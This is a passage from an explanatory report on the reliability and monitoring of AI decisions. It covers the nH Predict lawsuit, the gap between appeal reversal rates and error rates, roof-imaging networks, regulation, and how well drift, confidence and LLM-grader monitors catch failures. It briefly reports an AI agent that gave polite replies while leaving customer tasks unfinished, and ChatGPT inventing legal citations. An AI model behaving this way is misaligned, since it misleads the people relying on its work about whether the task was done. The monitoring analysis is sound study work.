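In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two claims based on the insurance contract continue. They depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court can therefore decide these claims without determining whether the program was accurate.

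The two sides then disagreed about what evidence UnitedHealth had to hand over. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement (*Order*, 2026). The company must also disclose how its internal AI review board oversaw the program. It may withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict, which the court did not consider relevant to a contract dispute. The order did not resolve whether the program determines coverage.

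On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs argue, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), that customers overpaid for policies that did not deliver the promised reviews. The same ruling gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the expert evidence concerns whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of all affected customers. When UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September, the court had not approved such a class action or ruled on whether nH Predict caused any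 refusal.

The public filings don't establish whether nH Predict is a neural network. Both sides' descriptions of how it matches a patient to similar ones would fit a lookup table, decision trees or a neural network. The filings also don't give its full list of inputs or any results from a held-out test. If the method is simple, only secrecy makes it opaque, but the court's order lets the company withhold the parts an independent expert would need to test the program. The case is therefore better evidence about secrecy than about the complexity of neural networks.

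### Where the 90% error rate comes from

In the complaint's first paragraph, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows its model "has a 90% error rate", a figure that many news stories and social media posts have repeated. They base it on a later claim that appeals reverse over 90% of challenged refusals. They cite no source for that claim and make it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not claim to know first-hand. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) also traces the figure to the share of challenged refusals that were reversed, although Potter is a critic of the industry. UnitedHealth denies the claim and says it appears to relate to market-wide data.

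The complaint's figure of 0.2% for the share of patients who appeal comes from a study of a different market, the Affordable Care Act plans that people under 65 buy. The share for Medicare Advantage was 11.5% in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by the health policy research organisation KFF.

A reversal rate of 90%, even if accurate, would not be the program's error rate, because it covers only the refusals that patients appeal. Suppose the program makes 1,000 forecasts, the insurer refuses 100 of those patients, ten appeal and nine win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the appeals have revealed only nine mistakes in 1,000 cases. They don't show how many of the other 90 refusals were wrong, and no patient appeals a forecast that was too generous. By the company's account, the doctors would also be responsible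 for the nine mistakes, not the program.

A successful appeal doesn't prove that the insurer was wrong to refuse the original request. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a necessary document. KFF's later analysis, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), adds that an insurer may give in for strategic reasons. If the insurer rejects the appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's star rating, a government quality score that customers can see. An insurer that expects few appeals can concede them all with little loss.

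Several of the plaintiffs' own appeals failed, which does not fit the idea that almost every appeal succeeds. Glennette Kell won her first appeal to an independent reviewer in September 2023 and lost her second two weeks later. Carol Clemens lost in December 2023 and again in February 2024. The complaint says Clemens could not eat solid food or walk without help at the time of the first decision, so the reviewer may have been wrong. If reviewers can wrongly reject appeals, the number of reversals may understate errors as well as overstate them.

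### How appeals hide most of the evidence

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) and refused 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals (about 470,000), and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those (about 380,000). Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million refusals. If one in ten of those was wrong, that would be about 360,000 mistakes, almost as many as the refusals reversed on appeal.

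The correct answer, or label, is available only for contested decisions, which are not a random sample. This is known as the selective labels problem. People may be more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a persistent doctor or a relative with time to make phone calls, and less likely if they are very ill.

The appeal counts do set limits on the share of refusals that were wrong. Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. If every appeal ends with the right answer, the share of all refusals that were wrong lies between

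a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

For 2024, the lower limit is 9%, which would be correct if every refusal without an appeal was right, and the upper limit is 98%, which would be correct if all of them were wrong. The limits are far apart because so few people appealed, and deciding the appeals more carefully would not bring them closer.

Two insurers can therefore have the same appeal record but very different error rates. In this invented example, each refuses 10,000 requests, and the people who decide the appeals are always right.

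| | Insurer X | Insurer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful appeals | 900 | 900 |
| Reversal rate | 90% | 90% |
| Refusals that were actually wrong | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong refusals that appeals revealed | 45% | 11% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody contested | 1,100 | 7,100 |

A regulator with only the first three rows could not tell the insurers apart. To do so, it would have to review a random sample of the refusals, including those nobody appealed.

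In a 2022 report, the US health department's inspector general estimated that 13% of prior authorisation refusals in one week of June 2019 were for requests that met Medicare's rules. More than 80% of appeals in 2019 succeeded, which is strong evidence that the reversal rate is a poor guide to the error rate. KFF's figures for 2019 imply that appeals overturned only about 6% of all refusals, because people appealed just 7.5% of them. If each of those reversals corrected a real mistake, appeals corrected about half of the wrong refusals. The share would be lower if some reversals depended on new documents.

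Selective labels can also affect a program that learns from past decisions. If an insurer stops paying on day 16 and the patient goes home because the family can't afford to continue, the database may record a 16-day stay. A model trained on this record would treat 16 days as normal for the next similar patient. The forecast would then look accurate because the insurer's decision helped to shorten the stay. The public filings don't show whether nH Predict's database includes such stays or corrects for them.

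### The 97% reversal rate at naviHealth

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, the setting of the nH Predict dispute. The 19 insurers in the report refused 12% of the requests they received in June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and 95% of the appeals succeeded. Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026) repeats the federal counts of about 13,500 refusals, 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 11,000 or so refusals.

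NaviHealth handled half of the requests, including some for insurers other than UnitedHealth. It refused 14%, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, concluded in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that contractors' "algorithm or AI tools get the decision wrong with this level of frequency".

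The figures don't support that conclusion. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before these refusals. If so, the 97% covers decisions made without it. The rate is also close to the 95% for all 19 insurers, so it isn't particular to naviHealth. High refusal rates can evidently arise without the program. The company says it does not use nH Predict for long-term or rehabilitation hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered the court no evidence against this. Yet naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals, more than either the insurers' own staff or other contractors, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

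Testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) repeats a finding by US Senate investigators that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. NaviHealth began reviewing this care for UnitedHealth in July 2019. The timing suggests that its program may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the increase alone doesn't establish which of them was responsible. AJMC's *Insurers’ AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny* reports that the investigators called the data troubling "regardless of whether the decisions" came from predictive technology or human discretion.

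The 2026 figures are much stronger evidence of poor first decisions, whether people or software made them. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals to cover nursing facility care. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, blames missing documents for part of the problem, and that may be true. But an insurer that reverses nearly every appealed refusal could spare many patients a delay by requesting the documents before it decides.

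The inspector general also found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everybody else, a difference the average did not show. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote in a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare that naviHealth's refusal rate for these residents was nearly 50% higher than other insurers'. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a nursing home already provides some care. Still, the pattern resembles System B, whose errors all fell on one small group of customers. Looking for such a pattern requires data on individual requests, which Medicare does not yet routinely collect by type of service. It began a pilot in 2026 and expects to make more detailed reporting compulsory in 2027.

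### Roofs photographed from the air

Home insurance is a clearer example of neural network use. Companies such as Cape Analytics, Nearmap and ZestyAI train image networks on aerial photographs of houses, which people have labelled for features such as missing shingles, stains or overhanging trees. An insurer can use the network's rating of a roof to set a price, request repairs or refuse to renew a policy.

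The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that an insurer had dropped a homeowner in northern California because aerial images showed her roof had reached the end of its life. She paid for an inspection, which found the roof should last another ten years, but the insurer refused to reconsider or let her see the images. The same year, the privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn wrote in Business Insider that Travelers had moved to cancel his policy after an automated analysis found moss on his roof.

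These cases show that customers and insurers can disagree sharply about a roof's condition, and that the customer may have no way to check the evidence. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because journalists hear from people who feel wronged. Neither story makes clear how much of the decision depended on a neural network and how much on a person looking at the same photograph. Travelers told Business Insider that AI analysis was not critical to its underwriting decisions and that it might consult aerial images as part of a wider review. UnitedHealth likewise describes nH Predict as a guide.

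Insurers have good reasons for using the images. Old roofs leak and fail in storms, and photographing a whole city from an aircraft is cheaper and safer than sending inspectors onto its roofs. Regular photographs also reveal damage the customer has not noticed. Human inspectors can also be wrong, and may visit a house only once in many years.

A network with high overall accuracy can still be wrong about most of the roofs it flags. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses, 3,000 of which have bad roofs, and the network flags 90% of the bad roofs and 3% of the sound ones. It is right about nearly 97% of the houses, but it flags 2,700 bad roofs and 2,910 sound ones. The insurer could not tell from these totals whether shadows, harmless stains or solar panels caused the false alarms.

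Selective labels make such mistakes especially hard to discover here. An insurer learns that it should have flagged a roof when the roof leaks and the customer makes a claim. If it drops a house with a sound roof, it never learns that the roof lasted another ten years, because somebody else now insures the house. The insurer's records will therefore accumulate missed bad roofs but almost no false alarms.

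The insurer could correct this without understanding the network's weights. Before acting on the flags, it could send inspectors to 200 randomly chosen flagged houses. It could then estimate the share of false alarms to within about seven percentage points, and might learn from the inspectors' notes what the false alarms had in common.

### Rules on automated refusals

US rules on health insurance mostly limit who may refuse care. Since 2024, a Medicare rule has forbidden Medicare Advantage plans from using stricter coverage criteria than the government's own programme. In guidance that year, Medicare's administrators explained that insurers may use an algorithm to help with a decision but must consider the individual patient. Insurers can't end payment for a nursing facility based solely on an algorithm's forecast of the length of stay. A California law that took effect in 2025 goes further,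 allowing only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

Such rules would forbid the practice that the nH Predict plaintiffs allege. But an insurer can comply without knowing how often its program is wrong or for whom, as long as a qualified person makes the final decision. The rules' value therefore depends on how carefully that person checks. A second Medicare rule, from 2024, addresses opacity more directly by requiring insurers to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation. A patient can dispute "the records show no need for daily therapy" more easily than an unexplained refusal, although the insurer can give such a reason without disclosing that a forecast prompted the review.

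The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued it in some form. It covers all types of insurance and mainly explains how existing law applies to AI. It directs insurers to keep a written programme for managing their AI systems, test them for errors and unfair discrimination, and check the products they buy from other companies. Regulators may ask for the records. The bulletin does not ban opaque models or set a maximum error rate. It also does not require insurers to publish their test results, so a state examiner may learn about a failure mode that customers and other insurers never hear about.

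The EU's AI Act is more demanding but narrower. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Developers must manage known and foreseeable risks, document the systems' accuracy, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Insurers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027.

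These duties could uncover some failures that appeals miss, since a developer has to examine the system's accuracy before anyone complains. But they depend on the developer foreseeing the risks, and the category excludes most of the decisions in Marta Silva's case. Her insurer was handling a motor claim, not pricing life or health cover, so the category would not include the risk network that scored her claim at 0.70.

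## Studies of automated monitoring

Marta Silva's insurer can look for mistakes without waiting for an appeal or a lawsuit by running a monitor, a program that checks its networks as they run and raises an alarm when there are signs of a problem. A monitor seldom has the right answer for comparison, so it relies on an indirect signal, such as an error message, a change in the incoming claims, the network's confidence or another model's output. In published tests, monitors detect breakdowns and large changes fairly well but often miss wrong answers to ordinary-looking inputs.

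### Service errors

The simplest monitors count failed requests, measure delays and check that each program is still running, without examining the system's answers. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) call a failure "loud" if it sets off one of these monitors and "silent" if it doesn't.

Pandey and Singh draw their examples from software that passes messages between applications and language models, which is also their employer's business. In one loud failure, 100 programs received a temporary error and all retried at the same fixed intervals. They overloaded the provider each time, and 25% of their requests failed permanently. In a silent failure, two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and saved the result, so the second save erased the first process's addition. Every request returned a success status, and Pandey and Singh noticed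 the fault only because a separate measure of answer quality fell. Their catalogue has only five failures, two of them silent, which is too few to show how common each kind is.

All the networks that handled Silva's claim ran normally. A service monitor would have recorded nothing but successes.

### Changes in the inputs

A drift test compares recent inputs with those from a period when somebody checked the network's work. Banks and insurers often use the population stability index. An analyst divides the inputs into groups and calculates

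PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

where bᵢ is group i's share of the inputs in the earlier period and aᵢ is its share now. The index is zero if nothing has changed, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. System B made all its errors on Portuguese claims. If these grow from 4% to 20% of the total, the index is

(0.20 − 0.04) × ln(0.20/0.04) + (0.80 − 0.96) × ln(0.80/0.96) = 0.29

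If the insurer's files record the language of the notes, the insurer would get a warning as its error rate rose from 2% to 10%, possibly before any customer complained.

However, the index measures the size of a change, not the harm it does. If claims for blue cars grew from 4% to 20%, the index would again be 0.29, even though a car's colour may have no effect on errors. In the earlier example, electric scooter accidents rose from 0.1% to 5% of claims and the number of errors rose fifty-fold, but the index would be only 0.19, below the usual threshold.

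### Confidence under a distribution shift

A network that chooses between several answers gives each one a score, z. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The highest probability is the network's confidence in its answer, and a monitor can send answers with low confidence to a person. A fixed cut-off has a predictable effect only if the network is well calibrated. To measure this, engineers sort checked answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

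ECE = Σ (nₛ/N) × |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|

where nₛ is the number of answers in group s and N is the total. Suppose a network gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 95%, of which 90% are right, and 400 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 60% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 7 percentage points.

A common fix, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant T before applying softmax. If two answers have scores of 2 and 0, the network's confidence is 88% without scaling. With T = 2 it drops to 73%, and the chosen answer stays the same. Engineers choose T on held-out data, so the fix may not work as well on other data.

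Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested temperature scaling under distribution shifts. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to predict clicks on advertisements from a table of 39 details, then randomly replaced some of the categories in the table. They compared temperature scaling with an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities from ten networks trained from different random starts.

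| Calibration error, in percentage points | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), median over all distortions | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Small photographs, level exceeded by a quarter of distortions | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet photographs, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet photographs, level exceeded by a quarter | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
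| Advertisement clicks, median | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Advertisement clicks, level exceeded by a quarter | 13.5 | 14.9 | 14.1 |

Temperature scaling helped on photographs, but less as the distortions grew. Ensembles did better under distortion. One likely reason is the variation that D'Amour's team found between copies of a network. If ten copies fail on different photographs, they disagree about the difficult ones, and averaging their predictions lowers their joint confidence. Five copies gave most of the benefit, though running them takes about five times as much computation as running one.

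The advertisement data most resemble an insurer's table of customers and claims, and temperature scaling made calibration worse on these data. The ensemble predicted clicks more accurately than the plain network under most shifts, but it was no better calibrated.

Confidence was even less reliable for inputs outside the categories a network had learned. In one test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in DNA from 60 other kinds. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

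### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A monitor can be useful even when its confidence percentages are inaccurate, as long as it tends to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

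In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), plain softmax confidence scored above 0.75 on every dataset, and none of the more advanced methods consistently beat it. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods more broadly, across several kinds of shift. They measured the error rate that remained after removing a network's least confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off. No published method beat softmax confidence across all the shifts, and several did badly on more complex data than their inventors had used.

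*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark of medical images under shift in which no single score was best everywhere. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested whether a monitor improves if it also uses an image's distance from the training examples. Confidence alone did at least as well as distance, though this experiment involved no shift. With only 250 checked images to set its threshold, the combined monitor could not guarantee an error rate below 5% among the answers it accepted.

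Jaeger and colleagues also found that storing a network's scores with too little precision can badly weaken a monitor. When they saved the scores with 16 bits instead of 64, many of the highest confidences rounded to exactly 1, which erased the differences between them. On one set of small photographs, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.69. The network's accuracy did not fall, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

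### A chest X-ray network at new hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Groups of radiologists supplied the correct answers.

At the original hospital, one of the networks detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford it detected 0.8%, or about one of 121. It still ranked patients well, giving a random patient with oedema a higher score than a random patient without it more than 82% of the time. Detection dropped because nearly all the scores fell below the threshold that the researchers had set at the original hospital. Stanford could correct this by choosing a new threshold, but it would need some X-rays that its own radiologists had checked.

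Detection improved for other conditions. The second network detected 49.5% of partial lung collapse cases at the original hospital and 70.0% at Stanford. A hospital that measured only the average change would not know which diagnoses had become less reliable.

The networks' confidence helped modestly in separating true positive findings from false ones, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the first network's positive findings were wrong, compared with 42.1% of the half with the highest confidence.

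The researchers also tested whether saliency maps could reveal errors, reasoning that a network is more likely to be right if it relies on the chest rather than the edge of the picture. Adding this information to confidence never raised the AUROC by more than 0.011, and for the first network it made error detection worse in Hanoi. Findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the original hospital, but more likely to be right in Hanoi. The maps changed between hospitals, so a monitor could use them to detect a shift. But the direction of the change varied, and Chapagai and colleagues conclude that a shift alone doesn't show whether the decisions have become less reliable.

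### Out-of-distribution detectors

Some out-of-distribution detectors measure how far a network's internal signals for a new input are from its signals for the training examples. Jaeger and colleagues object that researchers usually grade such detectors on whether they recognise unfamiliar inputs, although users want to know whether the network's answer is wrong. These are different tests, because a network may handle an unfamiliar photograph correctly and fail on a familiar one.

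When the team graded the detectors on errors, they did well only on inputs very different from the training data. On tissue slides from new hospitals, the average error rate among the answers kept was 6.3% with plain confidence and 9.5% with a distance-based detector. On pictures from wildlife cameras in new places, the rates were 7.1% and 17.0%. When a network trained to read house numbers received pictures of animals and vehicles, the detector's rate was slightly lower, at 4.9% compared with 5.3% for plain confidence.

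Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no detector can work in every situation. They asked whether a program that sees only familiar examples can learn to recognise all kinds of unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are, the program's expected error approaches the lowest that its type of model could achieve as the number of familiar examples grows.

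If α is the share of unfamiliar inputs, the task is learnable only if, for every value of α,

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose half of an insurer's familiar car claims and half of its new scooter claims contain identical-looking close-ups of a dent. A detector that flags nothing makes no errors on car claims, and one that flags everything makes none on scooter claims, so the right side of the equation is zero. But no single detector can avoid errors on both. If scooters make up 10% of claims, the best detector accepts the close-ups and misses half the scooters, an error of 5%. If they make up 90%, the best detector flags the close-ups. The training data contain no scooters, so the insurer can't tell from them which situation it will face.

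Fang's team proved that even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never look alike, ordinary fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are so many possible ones that the guarantee may have little practical value.

The theorem doesn't show how badly a particular detector will do on a particular shift. The team also proved that detection is learnable in some realistic conditions, for example when the unfamiliar images clearly differ in subject and style, which fits Jaeger's results. The team recommends designing different detectors for different situations, because "we should not expect a universally working algorithm".

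Later theoretical work has refined this result but not overturned it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar limits for detectors that only have to rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. Under this definition, detection becomes learnable in several cases where it had been proved unlearnable, but some tasks remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap.

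### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

A hospital that has just installed a network may have thousands of new X-rays and no checked diagnoses for them. Several programs are designed to estimate the network's accuracy without those diagnoses.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains one method, importance weighting, which reuses old cases with known answers and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. If Portuguese claims grow from 4% to 20%, each old Portuguese claim counts 0.20/0.04 = 5 times, and every other claim counts 0.80/0.96 = 0.83 times. System B gets half the Portuguese claims wrong and no others, so its estimated error rate rises from 2% to 10%, the correct figure. The method assumes that similar inputs still have the same right answers. If a new law required insurers to pay claims they used to refuse, the files would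 look the same and the estimate wouldn't change.

Other methods estimate the error rate from the network's confidence. Suppose a network gets 10% of its checked cases wrong. An engineer finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below. If 18% of the new cases fall below that level, their estimated error rate is 18%. This works only if the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same, and *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many calibration methods struggle to keep the two aligned after the data shifts.

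Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, estimate a network's error rate using CLIP, a general-purpose image model trained on much broader data. They combine the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measure how well the original network agrees with the combination. Across ten image benchmarks, their estimates differed from the true error rate by an average of 6.53 percentage points, compared with 6.72 for the next-best method. Replacing CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, raised the average difference to 7.32 points, so the choice of second model mattered more than the improvement over the next-best method. They assume that the list of possible answers stays the same.

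An error of 6.5 percentage points is acceptable for detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%, but too large for an insurer checking whether wrong refusals have risen from 2% to 4%.

Methods in other fields depend on their own assumptions. For radar object detectors, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most estimates from the better of two methods were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. That method uses the mix of answers in the training data as a reference, so a real change in how often objects appear could make its estimates inaccurate. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a program on earlier datasets, where the network's accuracy is known, to predict accuracy from the size and type of a new shift in the data. This presumably works best when the new shift resembles the earlier ones.

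All these methods estimate an average. The insurer would still not know which claims to reopen.

### Later outcomes and spot checks

Companies can also look for failures after deployment. Waymo found the first known school-bus failure by monitoring its cars on the road, but the faulty software was already in wide use by then. Insurers learn less this way because the outcomes they see depend on their own decisions (the selective labels problem), which hides most wrong refusals.

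A random spot check avoids this problem. If experts recheck 200 randomly chosen decisions a week, System B's rise in error rate from 2% to 10% would increase the expected number of errors they find each week from four to 20, which is hard to overlook. Changes in the rate of rare failures take much longer to detect. If the error rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the experts would find about two errors every five weeks instead of one, and they would need about a year to be reasonably sure that anything had changed.

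### A second model as grader

Many companies now ask one language model to check the work of another. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested this on 660 attempts by an AI agent to handle requests from airline and retail customers. The agent often wrote a polite reply and stopped before finishing the job. The researchers checked the final state of the company's database and found that only 64 attempts had succeeded.

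The grader, Mistral-24B, read each attempt and labeled 99% of them failures. Most of these labels were correct, but 90% of the attempts failed, so a grader that always answered "failed" would also have been right most of the time. Mistral-24B's probabilities ranked failures above successes no better than chance (AUROC 0.433, 95% confidence interval 0.358 to 0.501). Using the agent's step count as the predictor gave an AUROC of 0.716.

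A monitor that compared the agent's internal signals with those from successful attempts did better. For each step, it calculates

z = √( (1/d) × Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² )

where hᵢ is one of the d signals, and μᵢ and σᵢ are that signal's mean and standard deviation in successful attempts. The attempt's score is its largest z, and the researchers set the alarm at a level that 10% of successful attempts would exceed. The same procedure could test for drift in other networks.

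This monitor had an AUROC of 0.787, but only 0.624 on a set that excluded every attempt in which one of the agent's tools returned an error message. It also needs access to the model's internal signals, which a customer of a secretive company won't have.

A test of one grader with one set of instructions is weak evidence against the approach, and stronger models may do better. But Naagarajan and Streif cite a separate study of similar tasks in which five graders, tried with five prompting strategies, never scored above 0.65. Mistral probably did poorly because it read the conversation but not the database, and successful and failed attempts can end with the same polite words.

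A grader that read the English summary of Silva's medical notes would probably have approved the refusal, while one that listened to the recording might have caught the error. Access to the source doesn't guarantee detection, since the best translation error detector in an earlier test compared each translation with its source and still did much worse on subtle changes of meaning.

### When failures are rare

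Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an insurer's networks make a million decisions, of which 1,000 are failures. A monitor that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the sound decisions would raise 900 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones.

- Real alarms: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- False alarms: 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950
- All alarms: 50,850

Only 1.8% of the alarms point to real failures, and 100 failures raise no alarm. A clerk who spends five minutes on each alarm would need about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work, to check them all. The monitor would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 sound decisions for half of its alarms to be real.

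The monitor still finds many more failures than random checks would, since a random sample of 50,850 decisions would contain only about 51. The insurer could also have its clerks review the most suspicious cases first and stop when the budget runs out, as Naagarajan and Streif recommend for their own monitor.

The same monitor would be far more useful if failures were common. With 200,000 failures in a million decisions, it would raise 180,000 real alarms and 40,000 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be real. To judge a monitor, a buyer therefore needs to know roughly how often the network fails, as well as the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates.

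### Tesla's visibility warnings

A monitor can fail at the same time as the system it checks, especially if both depend on the same sensors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes but requires a driver ready to take over, so it is not an automated driving system like Waymo's. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced a program to detect when conditions such as glare had degraded the cameras' view.

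NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the response to a fatal crash involving an FSD car on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update to the detection program the following day. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million vehicles.

By March 2026 the investigators had identified nine incidents, including the fatal one. In the crashes they reviewed, the program failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In some, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

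Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it, and it apparently expected no difference in the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, which the investigators believe could have led to under-reporting.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. On 2 July it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking which poor-visibility conditions FSD cannot recognise, how long FSD takes to warn the driver, and how many miles the cars drive each month. Neither document reaches a final conclusion on whether the cars have a defect.

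The investigators also want to know more about "direct photon-counting", a technique that Tesla said in April 2025 had eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026 they still had no information on when Tesla had introduced it or which cars had it.

Glare that hides a vehicle from the cameras may also leave the monitor without the evidence it needs. Butler and Finelli made a similar point about separately written programs, which tend to fail together on difficult inputs. A different type of sensor, such as radar, might fail under different conditions. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", though the title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

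### How many incidents are silent

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert went off and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

The method behind this figure is weak. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second person classified 20 of the incidents, but only by type of failure, and agreed with Bajaj every time. The incidents came from sources such as court documents, regulators' files and the press, where serious cases are more likely to appear. One incident was the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved accounting software, not a neural network. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of evaluation, a category that Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that category, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%.

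The 36 incidents aren't a random sample, because nobody can list an undiscovered failure, and a small fault that an alarm catches in minutes rarely reaches a court or a newspaper. Even if they were, the true share of silent failures could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. The study is good evidence that serious AI failures can escape existing monitors, but it doesn't show that half of all AI failures are silent.

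The differences between categories are more informative, although the numbers are small. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, and their median time to discovery was two hours. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were silent, and the median for the whole category was 72 hours. The median for evaluation failures was 720 hours, or 30 days.

Bajaj also distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known check would have caught if installed. Most of the evaluation, integration and model-drift failures are placed in the second group. A New York lawyer's brief cited six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked normal, but a search of a legal database would have shown that the cases did not exist.

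### Matching monitors to failures

The table shows which monitors are likely to catch each kind of failure early, find it late or miss it. Its entries apply when somebody has installed the monitor and acts on its alarms.

| Failure | Can catch it early | Finds it late | Usually misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service stops or slows down | Service-error monitor | Customer complaints | Monitors that read only finished answers |
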